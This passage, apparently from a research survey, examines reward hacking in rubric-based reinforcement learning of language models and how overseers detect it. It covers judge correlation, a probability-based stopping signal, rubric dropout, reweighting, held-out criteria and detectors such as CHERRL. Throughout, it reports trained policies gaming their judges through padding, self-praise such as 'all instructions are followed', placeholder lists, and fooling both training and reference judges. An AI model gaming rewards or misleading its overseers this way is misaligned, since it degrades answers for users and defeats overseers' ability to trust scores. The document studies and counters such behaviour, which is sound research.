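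Unanimity is less reassuring than it sounds, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions with 100 human labels each, such as whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\phi$, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

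independent judges. Kohli measured $\phi=0.39$, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. At the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Neither figure comes from rubric marking, where the correlation could be higher or lower. But if the panel members share a habit of marking too strictly, requiring all three to reject a criterion does little to correct it.

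HealthBench, with its physician-written criteria, offers a further check. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark the medical policies' answers to 1,000 of its conversations. The table sets those scores beside the panel's scores for the weak-judge run, which come from different questions:

| Training step | Panel score, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
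| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Under the weak judge, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and then slipped, while under the strong judge they kept rising until about step 350 and held steady. The agreement between the panel and an outside benchmark makes it much less likely that the panel invented the problem. The damage was modest, though. The weak-judge policy ended well above where it began, so by the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires the policy to end up worse than it started, neither measure shows hacking. (Both measures rely on rubrics. When Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubric away, judges preferred the untrained model.)

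The choice of reference judge can change how much worse the answers appear to get. In the medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training judge's model family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge from another family, failed on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before training. The judge from the training family also detected a decline, but a smaller one than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

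A more capable reference judge can also be misled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that some policies learn to mislead both the training judge and the gold-standard judge. The two scores then rise together, so the overseer sees no gap between them.

### A stopping signal without a second judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no marks at all, only the rubric's text and the policy's own probabilities. They call it the *self-internalization gap*, and it takes four steps:

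1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view.
3. Take the rubric away and calculate the probability of the same answers again.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all the answers.

If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word), the gap for an answer $o$ to prompt $x$ with rubric $C$ is

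$$\Delta=\ell(o\mid x)-\ell(o\mid x,C).$$

The gap is normally negative, because the policy assigns these answers a lower probability without the rubric. A gap of −0.4 means that each token is on average $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%, as likely without the rubric as with it. If training narrows the gap to −0.2, the figure rises to 82%, and the policy has moved closer to writing such answers without being shown the rubric.

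This is useful because the panel scores the policy's answers much higher when the policy can read the rubric. In medicine, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak-judge medical run, so the answers written with it were a fairly stable target. A narrowing gap therefore meant that the policy was approaching the target, not that the target was getting worse.

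In each of the four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Almost any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is a better test. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. For the three policy sizes trained on medicine with the weak judge, stopping at the narrowest gap would have given up at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's highest score.

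This signal is a serious alternative to inspecting components for deciding when to stop training. It gave a warning where the training judge's scores gave none, and it required no calls to another model. However, these comparisons found the best step in hindsight. During a live run, an overseer would have to wait long enough to distinguish a peak from a temporary fluctuation. The overseer would also need access to the policy's probabilities, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

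The gap can't show which criteria the policy is exploiting, so an overseer would still need marks from a better judge to find out. It also can't reveal faults in the rubric itself. If the rubric rewards padding, the policy will pad its answers when it reads the rubric, and the gap will narrow as it learns to pad without reading it.

### Overclaiming on new questions

*Rubric Dropout* repeats the two-judge comparison on questions outside the training set. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the policy's answers to the harder part of HealthBench or to ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

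In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The difference between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The fall in Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores matters more than the size of the difference, because if it were just a harsher marker, its curve would be lower but would still rise with the other one. A judge that became harsher as the policy's style changed could produce a false decline, so the researchers also looked at the answers. Late in training, these were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit, which an overseer could have spotted with a word count.

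The researchers call a criterion overclaimed if the training judge passes it and the stronger judge rejects it. This differs from the exploitation rate, which looks only at new credit and requires three judges to reject it. The table shows the marks at step 600 for two 8-billion-parameter policies, one trained normally and one trained with the researchers' remedy, which drops about half of the criteria at random at each step:

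| | Medicine, normal | Medicine, remedy | Science, normal | Science, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge passes | 87.7% | 87.1% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Stronger judge passes | 48.7% | 52.3% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Overclaimed | 41.5% | 37.9% | 43.4% | 34.7% |
| Stronger judge passes, training judge rejects | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The training judge rated the normally trained policies slightly better, but the stronger judge rated them clearly worse. In the normal medical run, the stronger judge disagreed with nearly half of the training judge's passes.

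The training judge's breakdown by category would have given an overseer little sign of a problem. Between steps 400 and 600, the normal medical run averaged 98.0% of the available reward on the training questions. The criteria it failed therefore carried only 2% of the weight, and nearly every category would have scored close to the maximum. A score that high might make an experienced overseer suspicious, but the overseer could see it from the total alone.

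Once the stronger judge had marked the answers, the breakdown helped locate the weaknesses. At step 600 in medicine, the normal policy met 31.3% of the criteria on awareness of the patient's context, while the policy trained with the remedy met 44.0%. The two were almost equal on communication. In science, the difference was 14 points on criteria that require comparisons and only about 4 on those that require examples. A developer could use these differences to decide which answers to read first or which criteria to rewrite.

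For detecting reward hacking, though, the criterion-level comparison added almost no information beyond the difference in total scores. Between steps 400 and 600, the 8-billion-parameter medical run had an average score difference of 40.3 points and an average overclaim of 40.4%. In five of the six normal runs, the two figures were within 0.2 points of each other. They were so close because nearly all of the training judge's errors were wrong acceptances. If it had wrongly rejected as much as it wrongly accepted, the total scores could have matched despite disagreements on individual criteria, and only the breakdown would have revealed the problem.

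### Dropping criteria at random

Randomly dropping criteria is meant to keep the rubric from giving the policy a fixed target. If a tidy template always earns credit for good organisation, training reinforces it at every step. With random dropping, the template earns that credit only on the steps that keep the organisation criterion. At least three criteria always stay, and all 16 answers to a question face the same subset, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The judge marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging, and an overseer can still log every mark.

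A short calculation shows what this does to a policy that relies on one trick. Let $c_k$ be the number of points by which an answer beats its group's average on criterion $k$. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being dropped, the answer's lead has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k c_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k c_k^2.$$

Suppose that $f=0.5$ and two answers each lead by 6 points on the full rubric. One gets all 6 from a single criterion, and the other gets 1 point from each of six criteria. Under dropout, both lead by 3 on average. But the first answer's lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 1.2. A trick that exploits a single criterion therefore still raises the average reward, but does so erratically, which may slow the policy in learning it. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have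 established the mechanism.

The next table gives the stronger judge's scores. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600, and "best" is the highest score at any check.

| Policy size | Domain | Best, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
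| 4B | Science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. In every row, the best score without dropout is higher than either late score with it, so a developer would have done better by stopping at the peak than by using dropout and continuing to train. For the largest policy in science, stopping at the peak would have raised the score by 17 points, compared with 7 for dropout. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of stopping because they use the highest of about 30 noisy scores, but the difference in science is far too large for that to explain. A developer can also use dropout and stop at the peak.

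The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers repeated one of its dropout settings, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, and the second run scored 23.1, which eliminates the 3-point gain. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, though it also comes from a single run.

Random dropping works less well when several criteria check the same thing. With 50% dropout, the chance of losing both of two near-duplicates is only 25%, so one of them usually remains to reward the same trick. One medical rubric has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children typically get a particular elbow injury. By comparing the wording of the criteria, the researchers' software sorted them into just five groups. Dropping each group as a unit raised the stronger judge's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. (The 2.8 comes from the 4-billion-parameter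 medical policy again, and it disappears if the comparison uses the first dropout run instead of the second.)

That rubric is also a good reason to read the criteria before training. One criterion requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy could satisfy both while giving the wrong age.

### Reweighting criteria by disagreement

A different approach puts more weight on the criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, point out that a criterion has no effect on GRPO when all the answers in a group pass it or all fail it, because it then adds the same amount to every score. About half of the criteria they examined were like this for an untrained policy. If a share $p$ of the answers pass a criterion, the variance of the verdicts is $p(1-p)$, which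 is zero at both extremes and highest when the group splits evenly. Their method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria with more varied verdicts, within limits, while keeping the balance between categories of criteria.

Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R won 24 of 30 comparisons with other ways of combining the marks and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. *Rubric Dropout* reports that POW3R did worse than ordinary training on its medical task. Late in training, POW3R's score from the stronger judge was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, and it overclaimed slightly more, at 42.2% against 40.4%. *Rubric Dropout* suggests that the criteria with varied verdicts may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit, so giving them extra weight would speed up the exploitation.

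That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 1.2-point difference is smaller than the difference between the two repeated dropout runs. The researchers also tested a simplified version of POW3R, without smoothing over time or balancing between categories. However, Tyagi and colleagues' evaluation judge, GPT-5.4-mini, is closely related to their training judge, GPT-5.4-nano. If both judges make the same mistakes, the evaluation would miss some of the exploitation.

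Verdict variance could also help an overseer who can make only a few calls to a stronger judge, though neither study tried using it this way. Only criteria whose verdicts differ within the group can influence the next update, so it makes sense to check those verdicts first.

### What a second judge costs

*Rubric Dropout* lists GPT-4o-mini at \$0.15 per million input tokens and \$0.60 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs \$3 and \$15, or 20 to 25 times as much. A rough estimate of the total cost could assume 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens to mark each answer. The science run covered 29,418 questions about 1.3 times, with 16 answers each, or roughly 610,000 answers.

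| Marking | Answers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge, all training answers | 610,000 | \$640 |
| Stronger judge, 703 test questions every 20 steps | 21,000 | \$500 |
| Stronger judge, all training answers | 610,000 | \$14,700 |

Periodic checks would therefore nearly double the cost of marking, but they cost a small fraction of what training on the stronger judge's marks would. A panel costs more. Each check by Mahmoud and colleagues runs three frontier models on 300 questions, which takes 900 calls even if each call covers a whole rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues note that many developers won't have such a panel.

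Some developers may prefer to use the second judge during training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes that two judges rate every answer and that the update exclude any answer on which their ratings differ too much. The policy then learns to score well with both judges, so an overseer would need a third for an independent check. Each judge also gives a single rating for the whole rubric, so there is no record of how an answer scored on each criterion.

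Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting an independent score alongside the training reward, and measuring the judge's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. Measuring them twice would take much less work than measuring them every 20 steps. It could show that the judge had become less reliable during the run, but not when the decline began or which earlier version of the policy to keep.

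## Failings that the rubric does not mention

Even if the training judge marked every criterion correctly, the scores would not show the overseer faults that the rubric doesn't cover. For example, an answer to the patient on blood thinners could include the false claim that leafy vegetables make the drug stronger and still earn all 13 points, because none of the four criteria covers diet.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

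Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in their strong-judge medical run, where wrong credit was fairly rare. They took answers to 500 medical prompts from the original model and from the fully trained policy, and asked their panel of three frontier models to compare them. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel without the rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

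| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the factual correctness scale, an answer with one or two wrong claims scores 5 and an answer with three or four scores 3, so the fall amounts to nearly one extra wrong claim per answer. Scores from all three judges showed the same pattern of one gain and several losses.

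These judges, though, had instructions to score five set qualities before giving an overall rating, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a reasonable view of medical advice, but it made the trained policy more likely to lose. No doctors were asked, and they might have given completeness more weight.

Judges without a rubric can also disagree wildly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran a similar blind comparison in four domains with two judges. The table shows how often each one preferred the untrained model:

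| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, five judges across two studies preferred the untrained model. In science, the preferred model depends on the judge, so it is hard to know what to conclude from Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge science run, where GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy only 37.6% of the time.

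### What the rubrics asked for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that their rubrics put too much emphasis on what to include and too little on what to avoid. A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for faults carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

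| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by original | Met by trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes something (all) | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Avoids faults (all) | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Makes no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids other named faults | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

An overseer plotting these components would have seen one rise 15 points and the other fall 2. If the fault criteria make up about the same share of items as of weight, there are roughly 1,100 of them, and the margin of error on the change is up to 4 points, so the 2-point fall would have looked like noise.

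The curve for incorrect statements is more worrying, because it rose slightly while the panel's ratings for factual correctness fell. The rise is also within the margin of error, but an overseer who checked that curve for signs of declining accuracy would have found none. One possible reason is that the criterion is all-or-nothing. Nearly two-thirds of the original model's answers already failed it, and an answer that goes from one error to three fails it just the same. (The curve for other named faults fell by 6 points, so splitting the fault criteria into two groups would have given the overseer a faint warning.)

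The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training. When they compared answers to the same prompt at different stages, those that met more of the inclusion criteria made more claims (correlation 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong was unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met (−0.01). This suggests that longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

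That analysis also shows that training logs can mislead readers when results are pooled across prompts. In the pooled data, responses with higher rubric scores seem to contain as many wrong claims or fewer, because hard questions produce both low scores and more errors. Higher scores go with more wrong claims only when comparing responses to the same prompt.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where criteria that check for faults carry 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating fell by only 0.24, which they consider consistent with HealthBench's better balance. But the policy didn't train on HealthBench's criteria, and the judges without rubrics never saw them, so the balance can't explain why those judges' ratings fell less. Length is a likelier explanation, because answers grew 1.7 times longer on HealthBench and nearly three times longer on the other prompts. A much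 better test would be to train two policies on the same rubrics, with extra fault criteria for one of them.

### Effort follows the weights

A small model shows why an unrewarded quality might decline. Suppose that a policy has a fixed amount of effort for each answer. It spends a share $e$ on covering more points and the rest on getting them right. Coverage is $\sqrt{e}$ and accuracy is $\sqrt{1-e}$, so each has diminishing returns. If the rubric gives them weights $w_c$ and $w_a$, the reward is

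$$R = w_c\sqrt{e} + w_a\sqrt{1-e},$$

which is highest when $e/(1-e) = (w_c/w_a)^2$. Suppose the policy starts with an even split, and that users care about both qualities equally.

| | Before training | After training, accuracy has weight 0.1 | After training, accuracy unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on coverage | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Coverage | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
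| Reward | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Quality to users | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Giving accuracy a weight of 0.1 does very little to protect it, but it lets the overseer see accuracy drop from 0.71 to 0.11. If the rubric leaves accuracy out, the log contains only coverage, which rises to a perfect score.

The medical rubrics listed some faults at a small weight, yet their curve hardly moved. In the model, the accuracy criterion measures accuracy perfectly, whereas the real fault criteria covered only some of what went wrong. The biggest loss was in conciseness, which a check for false statements can't detect.

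Economists have studied this problem in the design of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee who divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for attention, paying more for the measured ones draws attention away from the others. In the paper's best-known example, teachers paid by test results may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer can do better by paying a fixed wage, provided that employees will do a reasonable job without a bonus.

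The closest equivalent of a fixed wage is to train less, or to penalise the policy for moving away from the original model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a stronger penalty on its medical policy. The penalty restored the lost quality only at the point where the policy stopped learning, roughly as we would expect from the wage argument.

The analogy is limited because a policy has no fixed stock of effort, and a better grasp of medicine could improve both coverage and accuracy. Some rewarded behaviour also does direct damage. For example, padding an answer with extra facts makes it less concise.

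### When points for easy criteria hide a failure

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' diagnosis and blames the weighted sum. Under a sum, a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may earn no more than a reminder to drink water. The reminder is far easier to produce, so a policy can make up for a missed decision with a few easy points.

The researchers tested this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. They compared the ordinary sum with their method, ProRubric. ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups, gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it, and adds a clause to each group naming a fault that voids that group's credit.

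| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved either reward by about one point, so the last two edits essentially did not lower the summed reward. The dangerous test is a clear case of an unlisted fault, because no criterion prohibited it. These edits, like those that expose biases in reward models, require only the total reward, but someone has to think of them first.

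After training, ProRubric's medical policy scored 36.8 on a set of physicians' criteria, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model and 26.0 for the policy trained on the ordinary sum. ProRubric therefore recovered 38% of the score lost by training on the sum. Grouping the original criteria word for word, with no added clauses, recovered about a third. How a reward combines its criteria clearly matters, but most of the loss remains, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for much of it. ProRubric's added clauses themselves list faults that the original rubric left out.

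The better rewards are also less readable. ProRubric's judge gives one verdict per group, so an overseer can see that a group failed but not which criterion caused the failure. Having the judge score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss, but it produces no separate marks.

### People discover criteria by grading

Writing a longer rubric in advance would help only if its writers knew what to include. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied how people choose criteria for judging language-model outputs. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs and then selects automated checks that agree with those grades. Nine industry practitioners tried it.

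The participants kept revising their criteria as they graded. Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted an existing criterion to suit what the model tended to produce. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They point out that people need criteria to grade outputs but learn what their criteria are by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all down beforehand.

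A study of nine people can show that drift happens, but not how often or how much it matters. The study also didn't involve reinforcement learning, where outputs keep changing and should give people even more reasons to revise. An overseer who watches component curves without reading responses would miss those reasons.

### Adding criteria after an exploit appears

Developers can extend a rubric once they see what it missed. *CARE* (2026) recommends rewriting a criterion if it contains a loophole, and adding one if no existing criterion covers the new behaviour. It compares a suspicious response with an anchor, a reference response that has a similar rubric score but is much better. The two answers about the missed dose that both scored 0.77 would be such a pair if one of them had contained a fault that the rubric did not list.

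In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe adding criteria during a large training project at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. In the early stages of training, their policies quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined outputs with abnormally high rewards and sorted the recurring tricks into categories. One was self-praise, such as opening a response by saying that its advice is the most relevant. They wrote a separate rubric against these tricks and used it in all later stages. Their reward system also allows a veto, so failing a check for hacking can cancel the points from everything else.

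Huang and colleagues report that the sudden jumps in reward became less severe and that they could train for longer, but they give no figures for hacking before and after. Although their reward had a separate score for each dimension, they discovered the hacking by noticing unusually high rewards and reading the outputs.

Researchers at Meta found a similar trick by reading responses (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *AdvancedIF*). While they were training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, it began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. They added two criteria to every prompt's rubric. The response must be clean, without odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, without a final sentence that breaks off.

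These two criteria can change the reward far more than a fault criterion with a weight of a few per cent, because the reward is 1 if a response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. A single remark of this kind can therefore reduce the reward to 0. He, Li and colleagues say that the criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a qualitative comparison. In their example, a teacher asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the extra criteria follows most jokes with a note on which requirements they meet, then revises and repeats the whole set. The policy trained with the extra criteria just tells the jokes.

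They also compared ways of combining the marks. The all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1 on their benchmark, while a reward based on the share of criteria met scored 53.6. This seems to give only limited support to the case against sums, because the benchmark, like the all-or-nothing reward, counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion.

Self-praise can also be treated as a fault in the judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy's responses increasingly included claims to satisfy the rubric, even when they left out the derivation or explanation the prompt asked for. The researchers flagged these claims by searching for key phrases, then had a judge mark the flagged responses again, this time quoting the text that supported each mark. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight responses received full credit for 41.2% of prompts, so an overseer inspecting those scores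 would have seen only passes.

### Letting a model update the rubric

Reading outputs by hand is slow, so some developers have a language model do it throughout training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o3-mini to compare eight pairs of responses to each prompt. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. The model lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, leaving about eight per prompt after it removes duplicates. The policy then trains on both the original and the new criteria.

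Some of the additions, such as a criterion that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", target padding directly. The comparison happens before every update, so no one has to notice the padding first, and it doesn't have to show up in a curve.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from missing criteria. Suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, and that the rubric lists only some of them. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which training would push the policy if it used true quality, and $g_R$ the direction in which the rubric pushes it. Then

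$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\sum_{k\ \text{unlisted}}|w_k|.$$

The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters $\theta$. The sum is the total weight of everything the rubric leaves out, so listing another criterion that matters tightens the limit. Nobody can calculate the sum, since that would require knowing the missing criteria. The result also assumes that the judge marks correctly.

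The table compares policies trained on general prompts. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers over a fixed set of reference answers, and the last column gives this rate adjusted for length.

| Training rubric | AlpacaEval wins | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written criteria | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
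| Human-written plus updated criteria | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The updated criteria raised the win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after adjustment for answer length, so longer answers may account for much of the gain. With that adjustment, a fixed list of general criteria did just as well. Rezaei and colleagues report benchmark scores rather than rates of reward hacking, so the results don't show whether the updated criteria stopped any particular exploit.

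DR Tulu, an agent that searches the web and writes long research reports, uses a related method. A language model compares several responses to the same question and writes criteria for both strengths and faults. The system keeps the criteria that best separate the responses. Here too, a model finds the problems by reading the responses, and the main results are benchmark scores. Shan and Shao, who classify DR Tulu's criteria as evolving, warn that updating a rubric alongside the policy could create feedback loops and gradually change what the criteria mean.

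Changing the rubric also makes the training record harder to interpret. If a policy's reward falls from 0.8 to 0.7 after the system adds eight criteria, the policy may have got worse or the rubric may have got harder. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this problem in their evaluations by scoring every version of the policy on a fixed set of human-written criteria. But the new criteria could also help an overseer. If a criterion against needless detail suddenly appears for hundreds of prompts, the policy has probably begun to pad its answers.

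### Keeping some criteria out of the reward

A developer can also have the judge score criteria that never count toward the reward. Training then doesn't directly reward the policy for satisfying their wording, so they should remain a better guide to quality than the rewarded criteria. *Rubric Dropout* doesn't provide such criteria, because those it leaves out at one step can return at the next.

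*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to a test. HealthBench has detailed criteria for each conversation and a separate set agreed by physicians, which the researchers kept out of training. The second set asks whether the response gets the main decision right for that user, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on other medical rubrics and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro mark both sets:

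| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed criteria | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Physicians' held-out criteria | 54.1 | 26.0 |

Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury its advice to seek care in a long text.

The same judge marked both sets, so a better judge can't explain the difference. An overseer who had only DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on the detailed criteria would have concluded that the policy improved. The physicians' criteria added information that the reference judge's usual total lacked, and the drop of 28 points would be hard to miss. However, these were new measurements that splitting the existing reward into its parts would not have produced.

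Leaving criteria out of the reward isn't enough to make them useful for monitoring. The policy had trained on different rubrics, so the detailed criteria weren't in the training reward either, yet scores on them rose. They covered the same sort of thing as the training rubrics, so scores on both improved together. A random sample of held-out criteria would probably have the same weakness. A useful monitor has to measure a kind of quality that the reward doesn't cover, so someone must already suspect that it is missing.

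Holding a criterion out of the reward also removes the policy's incentive to satisfy it. In the model of coverage and accuracy, accuracy falls to 0 when it is moved out of the reward. This is a small loss if its weight was 0.1, since accuracy would otherwise be 0.11, but a large one if its weight was 0.5, since accuracy would otherwise be 0.71. A developer could instead write two differently worded criteria for the same fault and put only one in the reward. If the score on the rewarded criterion improved and the score on the other didn't, the policy would probably have learned to satisfy the rewarded criterion's wording. Nobody appears to have tested this, or to have compared overseers with and without held-out scores.

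Held-out criteria also become less reliable if the developer uses them to choose between policies. Suppose that 20 policies are equally good and that each held-out score has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will score nearly 4 points above the average by luck alone. The developer would need to score the chosen policy on new criteria to find out how good it is.

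## Automated detectors that read training records

Comparing a rubric judge's marks with a panel's, or with held-out criteria, requires extra judging. A developer who can't do that still has the training log, which normally records each prompt, response and total reward. Several research groups have built software that looks for reward hacking in such records. These detectors are hard to test because nobody knows when the hacking began in an ordinary run.

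### Adding a known bias to the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by creating the fault themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, scores each response with two judges. One gives an ordinary rubric score $J$ between 0 and 1. The other looks for a single feature, such as self-praise, and returns $b=1$ if it finds it and $b=0$ if not. The policy trains on

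$$r = J + 0.5\,b,$$

so an answer that earns half of the rubric's points and praises itself gets the same reward as a perfect answer that doesn't. The researchers log $J$ and $b$ separately.

They tried four biases, which favoured particular words, a polite or reassuring tone, self-praise, and a fixed format such as a three-part structure. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on each of two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, for a total of eight settings. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows instructions.

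The researchers define hacking as starting when the average gap between $r$ and $J$ reaches a threshold and, at the same time, the shortcut appears in a large enough share of responses with a total reward of at least 0.99. Both measures are averages over five steps. The researchers tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They used the most common onset from the 12 combinations as the reference, and the earliest and latest onsets as the range.

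The rubric score cancels out of the gap, leaving $r-J=0.5\,b$, so the average gap is half the share of responses in which the second judge found the feature. The three thresholds correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of responses. The onset therefore marks when the shortcut became fairly common, whether or not quality had stopped improving. In the runs that Wang, Hao and colleagues count as hacked, the rubric score did level off or fall while the reward kept rising.

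Six of the eight settings produced hacking:

| Setting | Reference onset | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy never exploited the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect these behaviours were too rare in those two settings for the policy to discover them in time.

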